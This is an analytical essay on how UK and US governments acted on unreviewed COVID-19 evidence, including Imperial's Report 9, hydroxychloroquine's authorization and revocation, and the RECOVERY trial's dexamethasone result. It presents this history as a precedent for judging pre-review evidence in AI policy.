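# Government use of unreviewed preprints during COVID-19 as a precedent for AI policy

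## Preprints, peer review and the bodies that advised governments

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments changed treatments, restrictions and vaccine schedules on the basis of findings that no journal had yet reviewed. On 28 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave emergency permission for the use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. It revoked that permission on 15 June, saying it was no longer reasonable to believe that the drug worked against COVID-19 (FDA 2020). *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), a University of Oxford press release, reported the next day that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. The researchers had not yet released a paper, but the UK's four chief medical officers told National Health Service doctors to use the drug "with immediate effect",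 according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. Later steroid trials confirmed the benefit.

The mistake rested more on reviewed science than the success did. The studies behind the March permission had appeared in journals, among them a French report on 20 patients. The June reversal relied partly on preliminary figures that Oxford investigators had sent the FDA in a letter. Those figures came from RECOVERY, the same trial that produced the dexamethasone result. RECOVERY had thousands of patients and assigned them to treatments at random, while the French study was not randomized.

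Officials who deal with artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. Much of the evidence on AI risk reaches them before any journal has reviewed it, in preprints, government test results, or system cards, which are developers' own reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Governments made a series of decisions on unreviewed evidence during the pandemic, and the outcomes of many of them are now known.

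### What the preprint servers check

A preprint is a complete research paper posted on a public server before a journal has had it reviewed. Physicists have shared work this way for more than thirty years, but medicine took up the practice late. In 2016, the life sciences still produced fewer than one preprint for every 100 journal articles, according to Levchenko, Parkin and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted 30,260 preprints on COVID-19 by the end of October 2020, about a quarter of everything published on the disease. By comparison, bioRxiv, a biology server, received ten preprints on Ebola during the whole West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

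About a third of COVID-19 preprints were posted on bioRxiv, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory opened in 2013, or on medRxiv, a medical server the laboratory later launched with Yale University and the publisher BMJ. Both servers screen manuscripts before posting them. According to medRxiv (2022), in-house staff first check that a manuscript reports research, that an ethics body has approved or exempted the work, that patients cannot be identified and that any clinical trial has a registration number. Software checks for plagiarism. A volunteer health professional then considers whether the manuscript is health research and whether posting it could harm the public. This usually takes two to four days. bioRxiv (2022) describes a similar process, with working biologists as the volunteers, that takes 24 to 48 hours and rejects about 5% of submissions.

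Nobody in that process has the job of deciding whether the paper is right. The servers' founders made this point in *Pandemic preprints* (The BMJ, 2021). Servers decline a paper as dangerous because of the damage it would do if its conclusions were wrong, not because of its quality. During the pandemic, they received many papers predicting from computer calculations alone that some herbal remedy or over-the-counter medicine would treat COVID-19. The servers could not check the calculations, so they began to require laboratory, animal or human results as well.

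The servers' founders said that they had tended to steer papers on adverse effects of COVID-19 vaccines toward journals, for fear that a mistaken one would put people off vaccination. They had the MMR vaccine scare in mind, and they conceded that critics could say this caution conflicted with their mission of speed. The choice is defensible, but it meant that any officials who relied on the servers to follow current science were less likely to get an early look at some of the findings most relevant to vaccine policy.

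The scrutiny a preprint receives after it is posted depends on who happens to read it. A preprint that likened parts of the virus to HIV drew 129 comments on bioRxiv, and its authors withdrew it within three days. But Fraser and colleagues found that only 16% of COVID-19 preprints on the two servers had received any comments there.

### What peer review adds

At a journal, an editor asks outside experts to look for weaknesses in a paper's assumptions, methods and conclusions. The authors respond, sometimes with new experiments or analyses, and the editor decides whether to accept the paper. In the life sciences, this takes about six months from submission to acceptance, according to an estimate cited by Fraser and colleagues, and journals reject almost half of submissions. Rejected authors then have to start again at another journal.

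Journals moved much faster for COVID-19, though how much faster depends on the measure. Fraser and colleagues found a median of 68 days from preprint to journal publication, against 116 for preprints on other subjects. *Global academic response to COVID‐19* found a median of five days from submission to acceptance, against 71.5 for papers on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. A count cited in *Open science saves lives* gives six days for papers from the first four months of 2020, and it was unclear whether some of them had been reviewed at all. Five days is enough to read a paper carefully but leaves little time to have a doubtful analysis redone, so a paper labelled "peer-reviewed" in the spring of 2020 could have had rather little scrutiny.

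Peer review standards did not fall at every journal. *Peer Review in a General Medical Research Journal* reports that editors at one journal received slightly more reviews per manuscript during the pandemic than before it (1.7 against 1.6) and rated more of them as high quality.

Even unhurried reviewers mostly work from the manuscript's tables and graphs and seldom see individual patients' data. Ravinetto, Caillet and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Preprints in times of COVID19* that journals have no systematic arrangements for giving reviewers the original data or the analysis code. The anaesthetist John Carlisle checked more than 500 randomized trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and found false data in 14% of them, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised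 Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports that the share was 44% where Carlisle examined individual patients' records. Those trials may not have been typical, so 44% is not a reliable estimate for medicine as a whole, but the gap suggests that reviewers without the data will miss a good deal. When *Anaesthesia* began a nine-month exercise in June 2023, asking authors for patient data and code at the review stage, nobody had yet studied whether such material was available that early, according to Bramley (2024) in *Ask, and it shall be given you*.

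On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published an analysis of hydroxychloroquine based on a multinational patient registry. Its authors retracted it two weeks later, and the FDA reviewers who had been considering it had to exclude it from their assessment.

Peer review still has value. Ravinetto and colleagues thought that it restrains overinterpretation and keeps out some poor papers, and they argued that trial findings available only as preprints should not be the sole basis for a new treatment. One of the paper's fourteen authors was Peter Horby, a chief investigator of the RECOVERY trial, who had said in the 2020 press release that dexamethasone "should now become standard of care". Applied strictly, the paper's rule would have delayed the use of dexamethasone until a journal published the trial's results.

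### Four kinds of unreviewed evidence

People often call anything a government used before peer review a "preprint", whether it was an actual preprint, a commissioned report, a company press release or an agency's own data. These sources differ a good deal in what an outsider can check.

A preprint is public and has the form of a full paper, with named authors, methods and results, so critics can start examining it the day it appears. A commissioned report is one requested by a government or its advisers, often from a university modelling team, and the advisory committee sees it first, while everyone else may have to wait. According to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, the UK government began releasing the minutes and papers of its main scientific committee on the pandemic only in May 2020, then promised to publish them within a month of each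 meeting but did not always do so.

A company chooses which numbers to give in its press release, usually from a trial of its own product. The dexamethasone announcement was also a press release, but it came from a university and included patient numbers and confidence intervals. Readers still could not have checked the analysis from it.

Agencies' own data are the records that a health agency gathers and analyzes itself, such as case counts, vaccination records and reports of side effects. Outsiders may never see the underlying files. The data can also be sparse. By late May 2020 the US government had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine but had outcomes for only 1,763 patients and no comparison group.

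Ravinetto and colleagues wanted to replace the word "preprint" with "unrefereed manuscript", even for preprints proper. They argued that "preprint" implies that printing is only a matter of time, and that it sounds like "Epub ahead of print", a label for articles that have already passed review. Their first objection is reasonable, since about a third of life-science preprints never reach a journal.

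### Who advised and who decided

In principle, UK ministers made the decisions and scientists only advised them. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis, advised the cabinet and COBR, the ministerial committee that directs the response. Its co-chairs were Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Two expert groups contributed to its work. NERVTAG, a standing group on new respiratory viruses, assessed the threat from the virus and also advised the health department directly. SPI-M-O combined the results of several epidemic modelling teams into agreed statements.

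Separate bodies handled vaccines. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a vaccine or medicine may be used in the UK. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises on who should get a vaccine and when. Its advice carries unusual weight because, as the Institute for Government explains, regulations from 2009 oblige the health secretary for England to carry out its recommendations as far as is reasonably practicable.

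In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mostly advises, issuing public health guidance and publishing findings in its own weekly report. The FDA decides whether medical products may be used. During the pandemic it did this through emergency use authorizations, which allow an unapproved product to be used in an emergency on a lower standard of evidence than full approval. To grant one, the FDA must find that it is "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective", and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The FDA must consider all the scientific evidence available to it, including well-controlled trials "if available". The law does not require that evidence to be peer reviewed, so it allowed the FDA to act on unreviewed findings.

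### How to read the results

Suppose 1,000 hospital patients get a drug and 1,000 do not, and 200 of the treated patients die, compared with 250 of the untreated patients. The risk of death is 20% with the drug and 25% without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.80, meaning a fifth fewer deaths with the drug. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

Chance affects these counts, so researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios that are plausible given the data. Here the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.94, all below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the study had only 100 patients in each group, with 20 and 25 deaths, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the interval would run from 0.48 to 1.34. The drug might then halve deaths or raise them by a third.

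The interval accounts only for chance, though. A drug that does nothing could produce the same result if the treated patients were younger on average. Suppose 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones die whether or not they get the drug. Doctors give it to 500 younger and 500 older patients, while the untreated group has 250 younger and 750 older. Then 200 treated patients die (50 + 150) and 250 untreated patients die (25 + 225), which gives the same ratio of 0.80 and the same reassuring interval.

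This is a weakness of observational studies, in which researchers compare groups that they did not assign. They can adjust only for recorded factors, such as age. A randomized trial assigns patients by chance, so with enough patients, the old and the frail are spread about evenly between the groups. This is why the FDA stated in its memorandum that only randomized trials could answer whether hydroxychloroquine helped hospital patients.

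Researchers subtract the risk ratio from one to get a vaccine's effectiveness. If vaccinated people fall ill at a tenth of the rate of unvaccinated people, the risk ratio is 0.10 and effectiveness is 90%. Researchers call this figure efficacy when it comes from a trial.

A confidence interval that includes 1 can still be informative. In RECOVERY, the interval for deaths on hydroxychloroquine ran from 0.98 to 1.26 (for a hazard ratio, which is similar to a risk ratio), so it was compatible with a reduction of at most 2%. For dexamethasone in patients who needed no help with breathing, the interval ran from 0.86 to 1.75, which is compatible with both a modest benefit and serious harm. The University of Oxford press release described this result as "no benefit", a stronger conclusion than the interval supports.

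## How unreviewed findings reached official advice

### From a research team to the prime minister

In the UK, a modelling result usually went through two committees, SPI-M-O and then SAGE, before it reached a minister. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the public inquiry's report on political decision-making, describes the process. It often began with a question from the Cabinet Office secretariat that served COBR or, from May 2020, from the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, though modellers also brought SPI-M-O plenty of unrequested work. Teams from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere presented their results to SPI-M-O and challenged one another's. SPI-M-O then gave SAGE a consensus statement, which SAGE discussed alongside evidence from its other groups. SAGE's secretariat also wrote up that discussion as a consensus.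 Whitty and Vallance signed off the minutes and briefed the prime minister.

Seeking consensus did part of the job of peer review, and Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that it added two days at most. In one respect it was more demanding than peer review, because members could compare a result with their own models of the same epidemic instead of just reading a manuscript. But the pool of critics was small. Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller in the group, thought that Imperial and the London School dominated it and that this made the advice less robust.

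Outside scientists had to wait to see SAGE's papers. Hallett found that a first batch came out on 20 March 2020 and a second on 30 March, earlier than the May date given by the Institute for Government. The minutes followed on 29 May, more than four months after SAGE's first meeting on the virus.

That month, the UK government's explainer *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* said that SAGE had used preprints to get the most current evidence, as well as work not published in any form. Officials had held back the unpublished work to give scientists time to publish it "through the usual academic channels". This is an odd reason to withhold the evidence behind national restrictions, although scientists' careers did depend on journal papers.

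The government later put a standard notice on papers it released. The notice on a meeting summary by NERVTAG (2020), about the variant later named Alpha, describes the documents as "pre-print publications" that have not been peer reviewed, and says authors can still submit the work to journals. This settled the worry about journals but used the word "preprint" very loosely, since the document summarized a committee's discussion, which most people would not call a research paper.

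### What Imperial's team supplied

van Elsland, O'Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team*, counted what one of the main modelling teams sent along this route. They belonged to the team themselves, and they set out to measure its influence, so they had no reason to undercount. They found 620 outputs between January 2020 and February 2022. Of these, 130 were available to SAGE, the chief scientific adviser or the chief medical officer, or considered by them.

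| Type of output | Number | Available to or considered by UK government meetings | Cited in at least one policy document worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 128 | 31% (of the 64 that the government had not released itself) |
| Preprints | 97 | 2 | 39% |
| Journal articles | 231 | 0 | 61% |
| News items | 112 | 0 | 16% |

The government itself released 116 of the 128 reports. It had commissioned 35 of those 116, Imperial's researchers had contributed to another 62, and 19 were consensus statements. Only seven of the team's 180 reports also appeared on a preprint server.

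The lack of journal articles is mostly due to slow publication. The team's reports and preprints that reached a journal took an average of 202 days to do so. At that pace, a report finished in mid-March 2020 would have been published in early October, long after the first lockdown. Of the 161 reports and preprints that van Elsland and colleagues followed, 71 had no journal version.

SAGE mainly saw reports written for government, which outsiders could not read until officials released them. These reports were unreviewed, as the common claim that SAGE "acted on preprints" suggests, but Imperial's were mostly not preprints in the usual sense. Under the government notice's use of the word, nearly everything Imperial supplied could be called a preprint.

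The count covers a single modelling team, and groups working on treatments or the biology of the virus may have relied more on preprints. "Available" is also a loose test, since SAGE's participants had the NERVTAG summary to read at their meeting on 22 December 2020 but did not discuss it. The count would also miss any journal article that a participant had simply read and remembered, and the UK government said in its explainer that participants drew on a great deal of published literature.

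### Report 9

The team's best-known report, Report 9, came out on 16 March 2020 without peer review. Neil Ferguson and colleagues adapted a simulation built for pandemic influenza, in which individuals infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care and that 0.9% would die. The last two rates came from the team's own analysis of early Chinese cases, which no journal had yet published. They also assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care, citing a personal communication from a clinician about early reports from the UK, China and Italy.

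Ferguson and colleagues estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others might halve the deaths, but around 250,000 people in Britain would still die, and peak demand for critical care would be at least eight times what hospitals could provide. The team concluded that the only viable course was suppression, which meant cutting contact across the whole population until each case infected fewer than one other person on average. They warned that this might have to continue until a vaccine arrived, perhaps in 18 months or more.

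The 510,000 figure needs very little modelling. In the simulation, 81% of Britain's roughly 65 million people caught the virus. If 0.9% of those infected die, that makes about 474,000 deaths. Anyone who accepted the fatality rate and expected the virus to spread unchecked would have estimated nearly half a million deaths. The simulation mattered much more for estimating the effect of each measure, which required the team to guess how people would behave. The team assumed, for example, that half of affected households would comply with quarantine.

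How much the report changed by itself is hard to say. SAGE had already advised on 13 March that there were no scientific grounds for delaying social distancing, according to *SAGE advice and political decision-making* (Evans, 2021), a study of its published minutes. On 16 March, SPI-M-O agreed a statement favouring the addition of general distancing and school closures as soon as practical. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced voluntary restrictions the same day and a lockdown a week later. In Scotland, officials scaled an Imperial model to the Scottish population, and the chief statistician, Roger Halliday, told the inquiry that this was "good enough to support decisions on initial lockdown". In the United States, President Trump quoted the 2.2 million figure on 29 March as he extended federal distancing guidelines.

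The code attracted fierce criticism. Ferguson wrote on Twitter on 22 March that it consisted of "thousands of lines of undocumented C", written more than 13 years earlier. The team released a cleaned-up version in late April, and software engineers complained that it could give different answers when run twice from the same starting point. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, then ran the code independently and got results close to the published ones. This showed that the program produced the numbers, but not that the numbers were right. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Wouter Edeling and colleagues found that 19 of the model's 940 inputs drove most of the variation in its output, and that the model could amplify uncertainty about those inputs by up to 300%. That seems a more serious problem than untidy code, since ministers got headline numbers without a range that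 reflected this uncertainty.

The figure of half a million deaths was a scenario, not a forecast. It assumed no control measures or changes in behaviour, a situation Ferguson and colleagues had called unlikely. Other critics still objected that half a million people had not died. According to Hallett, ministers failed to grasp the difference between scenarios and forecasts throughout the pandemic. In autumn 2020 they used draft worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown, and the press and some politicians attacked the modellers when events turned out differently.

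The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the March decision came too late. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) estimates that waiting a week led to about 23,000 more deaths in England by 1 July. That estimate also comes from modelling, so it is not an independent check on whether ministers were right to trust models.

### The American route

In the United States, CDC scientists produced much of the evidence behind the agency's guidance and published it in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which looks like a journal but does not usually have outside experts referee its articles. According to a 2011 history of the publication by Frederic Shaw and colleagues, each submission goes through several levels of clearance inside CDC, up to the director or a delegate, partly to make sure that it agrees with agency policy. Scientists who know the data well can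 catch mistakes this way, but they are poorly placed to push through a finding that suggests the agency's current advice is wrong. The process was also open to political pressure. Politico reported in September 2020 that political appointees at the health department had demanded to see articles before publication and had tried to change some of them.

CDC also posted "science briefs" on its website that explained the research behind particular guidance and cited both preprints and journal articles. The Department of Homeland Security kept a running document called the Master Question List, which summarized what researchers knew and still needed to find out about topics such as the incubation period and how long the virus survives on surfaces. Its references also included preprints. Preprints became common enough in American guidance that researchers later studied 600 of them.

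In August 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, announced an overhaul of the agency and admitted that its performance "did not reliably meet expectations". The Associated Press reported that one change was to release urgent findings as preprints instead of holding them for the weekly report. The weekly report was already much faster than most journals, so the CDC evidently decided that even its own internal clearance took too long in an emergency.

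### What citation counts can show

Several groups have tried to measure the influence of preprints by counting citations. Fraser and colleagues collected 81 documents on COVID-19 from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, the World Health Organization's scientific briefs and the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science. Fifty-two of them cited preprints, 255 times in total, and 209 of those citations were to papers on medRxiv. In those 52 documents, preprints typically made up less than a fifth of the references. Yian Yin and colleagues analysed about 38,000 policy documents for *Science* in 2021. Fraser and colleagues note that medRxiv was the fifth most cited "journal" in that dataset and SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists, was the eighth.

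These counts show that people who write policy documents read preprints, but they provide little evidence about whether preprints affected decisions. None of the three bodies in the smaller sample could order a lockdown or authorize a drug. Officials may also cite a paper to support a choice they have already made, and van Elsland and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish this from real influence.

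Imperial's figures show that policy documents around the world were most likely to cite the team's journal articles, the one type of research output that UK government meetings did not consider at all. On average, a citation came 256 days after the work appeared. The important decisions in the UK had often come months earlier, so anyone relying on citations alone would wrongly conclude that governments had waited for peer review.

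### The argument over "following the science"

UK ministers described their use of evidence as "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Their advisers came to dislike it. Whitty told the inquiry that it was a misunderstanding and potentially misleading, since ministers also had to weigh economic, social and operational concerns. Vallance thought that it blurred the line between advice and policy, and that people at times wanted to "slightly hide behind" the science. Johnson recalled seeing the limits of the phrase as early as 28 February, but the government kept using it.

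Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed. He saw no risk that the phrase would put too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians had considered the advice and then made the decisions. Hallett sided with the critics and concluded that the phrase had obscured ministers' accountability.

It also implied that there was one settled science to follow. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, complained that the committees put too much weight on consensus, and dissenting views did not appear in SAGE's minutes. Whitty replied that he and Vallance conveyed the range of opinion in person, but that was little help to anyone who had only the minutes. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made the best case for consensus. He said a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would just ask which one to believe, and would end up relying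 on one person's view. Hallett accepted this on balance but wanted future minutes to record how confident the group was and why, which SAGE had done only occasionally.

The consensus could also be wrong. According to the BBC, Vallance admitted that until mid-March 2020 scientists had mistakenly thought they could use restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

SAGE's remit caused a different problem. It covered science but not economics, and the government set up no equivalent body for economic advice. The Treasury never produced an overall estimate of the cost of locking down or of not locking down. Ministers therefore had detailed projections of deaths and hospital admissions but much vaguer information about the economic effects. Ministers were also telling the public that they were waiting for the science, while the modellers were waiting for ministers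 to signal whether lockdowns were politically acceptable. John Edmunds, of the London School, said that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because this was unclear.

Researchers disagree about where the main fault lay. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) blames the government for failing at critical times to take adequate account of scientific evidence. Evans also thought the failure was mainly political, because SAGE had clearly stated the limits of its knowledge in its minutes. But he argued that both scientists and ministers had delayed action by wanting more certainty than anyone could have had in time. If he is right, the lack of peer review did not hold the UK back in early 2020, since the advisers were willing to use unreviewed work but still waited too long for firmer data.

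Overall, Hallett found that SAGE had given high-quality advice and needed no fundamental change. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) had argued that nobody had offered a convincing alternative to SAGE. The inquiry recommended a public call for experts, because Vallance and Whitty had tended to pick people they knew. It also recommended publishing technical advice promptly, including economic advice. In its response, the UK government (2026) described open calls for experts as a longer-term ambition. It promised to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable in future emergencies, but said the government of the day could withhold advice if releasing it might do harm.

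## The same-day adoption of dexamethasone

SAGE played almost no part in decisions about treatments. Horby (2024) writes in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* that he knew of no significant recommendation it had made on them, though he attended 89 of its 105 COVID-19 meetings as chair of NERVTAG. NERVTAG set the approach on 21 February 2020, when it strongly recommended testing unproven drugs in centrally coordinated clinical trials. By then, Horby had applied for public money to run a trial in China. The funder agreed on 5 March but asked him to consider moving the trial to Britain or the EU, because the epidemic was fading in China and growing fast in Europe. Whitty and Van-Tam approved the plan for RECOVERY on 10 March, and the first patient joined on 19 March.

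On 16 March, Whitty and the medical director of NHS England also wrote to every NHS trust urging them to join the trial, according to *RECOVERY Trial*, a case study that the University of Oxford wrote for a national research assessment. So the officials who had to act on the result in June already knew the trial well and had backed it from the start.

### A trial that busy wards could run

Horby led RECOVERY with Martin Landray, an Oxford specialist in large trials. They kept the work for hospital staff to a minimum. A doctor or nurse entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug. In most cases staff filled in only one more form, when the patient went home, died or reached day 28. The researchers took much of the remaining information from records the NHS already kept. About 175 hospital organizations joined and enrolled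 10,000 patients in less than two months.

The trial began with four treatments: dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, the antibiotic azithromycin and the HIV drug combination lopinavir-ritonavir. Each treatment needed its own group of patients, but all four could share a comparison group, and the researchers could add or drop drugs without setting up a new trial. Horby said large trials of this kind cost several hundred pounds per patient, compared with thousands for a typical stand-alone trial.

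The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. The trial had no placebo, so doctors knew who was getting dexamethasone. That knowledge could affect whether they sent a patient home or used a ventilator, but it could hardly affect whether a patient was counted as dead. The researchers could also confirm deaths from several sources, including the national death registers.

Many treatment guidelines in early 2020 advised against steroids for COVID-19, partly because these drugs suppress the immune system while it is fighting a virus. Nicholas White, an expert witness to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), called the discovery that they worked "a surprise".

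### Eight days in June

On 8 June the trial's steering committee closed recruitment to the dexamethasone comparison. It had calculated that about 2,000 treated and 4,000 comparison patients would give the trial at least a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 16%, and enrolment had passed those numbers. Researchers who stop a trial because the results look good tend to exaggerate a drug's benefit. The committee's members had not seen the results, which guarded against this.

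Horby saw the result late on the Friday evening. "We had to try and break it," he told Watson (2022), in *Rise of the preprint*. Statisticians spent the weekend rechecking the analysis and looking for imbalances between the groups. The team issued its press release at lunchtime on Tuesday 16 June, and the NHS recommended dexamethasone within four hours. The preprint followed on 22 June and the paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 17 July.

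The comparison covered 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone and 4,321 assigned to usual care. The table gives the share who died within 28 days, as reported in the journal. It also gives the rate ratio, which can be interpreted like a risk ratio, and its 95% confidence interval at each stage of publication. The press release figures come from the University of Oxford's *Dexamethasone reduces death in hospitalised patients with severe respiratory complications of COVID-19*, and the journal figures come from Wiki Journal Club's *RECOVERY (Covid-19)*.

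| Patients on entry | Died: usual care | Died: dexamethasone | Press release, 16 June | Preprint, 22 June | Journal, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% | 0.65 (0.48–0.88) | 0.65 (0.51–0.82) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| On oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) | 0.80 (0.70–0.92) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| On neither | 14.0% | 17.8% | 1.22 (0.86–1.75) | 1.22 (0.93–1.61) | 1.19 (0.91–1.55) |

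Dexamethasone cut the death rate among patients on ventilators by 12.1 percentage points, which means it saved about one life for every 8 patients treated. Among patients on oxygen, it cut the rate by 2.9 points, or about one life for every 34 patients treated. *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* (Calzetta, Aiello and colleagues, 2021) gives uncertainty ranges for these estimates of 6 to 13 patients treated per life saved on ventilators and 22 to 79 on oxygen.

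The press release had given a figure of 25 patients on oxygen treated for each death prevented, so the benefit in that group looked smaller by July. One reason is that about 5% of patients had not completed 28 days when the team first analysed the data, and the gap in deaths narrowed as the remaining results came in. The change made no practical difference to the advice, because the drug was so cheap. Oxford estimated that treating eight patients cost less than £50, so even 79 courses would have cost about £500.

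The press release also probably mislabelled 99% confidence intervals as 95% ones. Its estimates match the preprint's, but its intervals are wider by about the amount that separates a 99% interval from a 95% one. It also gave a p-value of 0.0003 for patients on ventilators, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 if the drug did nothing. A 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.88 would imply a p-value nearer 0.005. The error only made the benefit look less certain than it was, but it was in the document that doctors had to rely on for six days.

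The press release reported "no benefit" for patients who needed no oxygen, and the preprint added that the results were consistent with possible harm. The NHS advice covered only patients on oxygen or ventilators, so British doctors who followed it would not have given the drug to patients who needed neither.

### What stood in for peer review

No journal had reviewed any of this by 16 June, but the trial had other safeguards. The researchers had registered it publicly and posted the protocol online, which stopped them from quietly switching to a more flattering outcome. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* reports that an independent committee assessed the interim results, which were to be made public only if the evidence on deaths was strong.

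The decision was easier because doctors had used dexamethasone for decades and knew its side effects, hospitals already stocked it, and it was licensed for other conditions. If the result had been wrong, the NHS could have stopped using the drug the next day with little disruption, though patients might still have been harmed. RECOVERY later tested a higher dose, 20 mg instead of 6 mg, and found more deaths among patients who were short of oxygen but not on ventilators.

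One choice in the analysis did deserve outside scrutiny. The patients on dexamethasone were by chance 1.1 years older on average than the others, so the team adjusted the results for age, an adjustment that was not in the first version of the analysis plan. Researchers who choose adjustments after looking at the data can steer towards the answer they want. The preprint disclosed the change and reported that the results were much the same without the adjustment. Someone who read only the press release would not have known about the change.

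Peer review could not have fixed the trial's remaining limits either. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* lists several, including that the trial had no placebo and grouped together patients on very different amounts of oxygen.

### The objection to announcing without data

The reaction in Britain that day was mostly delight, with some unease that the full results had not been published. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the RECOVERY trial reporting that dexamethasone reduces death*, the pharmacologist Robin Ferner hoped the team would publish its data as soon as possible so that doctors could "confidently put the treatment into practice". Penny Ward, of King's College London, said clinicians needed the detailed results, particularly for patients who were not on oxygen, and Ayfer Ali, of Warwick Business School, wanted to wait for peer review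 of the full results. Their caution was reasonable, since *The Lancet*'s hydroxychloroquine paper had been retracted less than two weeks earlier.

Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, defended the announcement. About 6,980 people entered UK hospitals with COVID-19 between 16 June and 15 July. Applying the trial's results to the patients who could take the drug, they estimated that the NHS saved 260 lives in that month by adopting it without waiting for the journal. They assumed that every hospital followed the new advice at once and that nobody would otherwise have had the drug. The second assumption is a little generous, since 7% of the trial's comparison group received it.

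This is a good argument against waiting for peer review. It is a weaker argument against waiting for a paper to read, because the preprint came out only six days later. At the same rate, waiting for it would have led to about 50 more deaths in the UK, and more abroad. That is still a strong reason to announce early, but the team could perhaps have avoided the choice by releasing a few pages of tables and methods with the press release.

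Knowlson and Torgerson thought that slow recruitment had done far more harm than any delay in publishing could have. Only about 15% of hospital patients with COVID-19 joined RECOVERY, and the share ranged from 3% to 80% between hospitals. They calculated that if half had joined, the result could have come on 9 April and saved another 2,880 lives. That date is too early, because most of the patients would have joined within the previous three weeks and the outcome took 28 days to measure. But a result in early May would still have reached many more patients than one in mid-June.

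### How quickly other countries moved

According to Oxford's case study, Saudi Arabia adopted dexamethasone on 17 June and South Africa on 20 June, both before the preprint appeared. India followed on 27 June. The World Health Organization pooled the results of several steroid trials before recommending steroids for severe cases on 2 September.

In the United States, a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health wrote the treatment guidelines. It recommended dexamethasone for patients on ventilators or oxygen and recommended against it for everyone else. The case study dates this to 17 July, the day the journal paper appeared, but it places the FDA's withdrawal of permission for hydroxychloroquine a month too late, and other accounts date the panel's recommendation to 25 June, three days after the preprint. If the earlier date is right, the panel wanted a full paper but did not require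 peer review.

American hospitals acted before the panel did. One large purchasing company reported a 610% rise in demand for dexamethasone within six days of the announcement, and the share of hospital patients with COVID-19 who received it rose from 28% on 14 June to 52% on 28 June. Later progress was less impressive. Across more than 550 sites in 42 countries, 70% of patients on ventilators and 43% of those on oxygen received steroids between mid-June and early November. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, a review, also found that doctors moved towards drugs that worked and away from those that did not, but slowly and incompletely.

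### Tocilizumab and molnupiravir

The UK took a bigger risk in January 2021 with tocilizumab, an antibody drug for rheumatoid arthritis that reduces inflammation. It adopted the drug for intensive care patients just as a preprint from REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care units, reported that it saved lives. Tocilizumab cost far more than dexamethasone. Although the evidence was randomized, earlier trials had produced conflicting results on whether the drug helped, so officials had to decide which trials to believe.

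Results from RECOVERY supported the decision the following month. *RECOVERY trial* (Horby, 2021) describes the testing of tocilizumab in patients who had low oxygen levels and signs of inflammation in their blood. Of 2,022 patients assigned to the drug, 596 died within 28 days, compared with 694 of 2,094 on usual care, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. That is about one life saved for every 27 patients treated. The benefit was additional to that of dexamethasone, so the NHS had been right to act, and it had gained a few weeks in the middle of the deadly winter wave.

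By the end of 2021 the arrangement was working less well. The government had acted on the dexamethasone result within four hours, but it took more than three months to provide RECOVERY with molnupiravir, a new antiviral pill. Horby and Landray pressed the health department from October 2021 to let the trial test the drug, and the department did not agree to supply it until 18 January 2022. Horby suspected that the terms of the government's purchase had caused the delay. Only 923 patients joined the comparison, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

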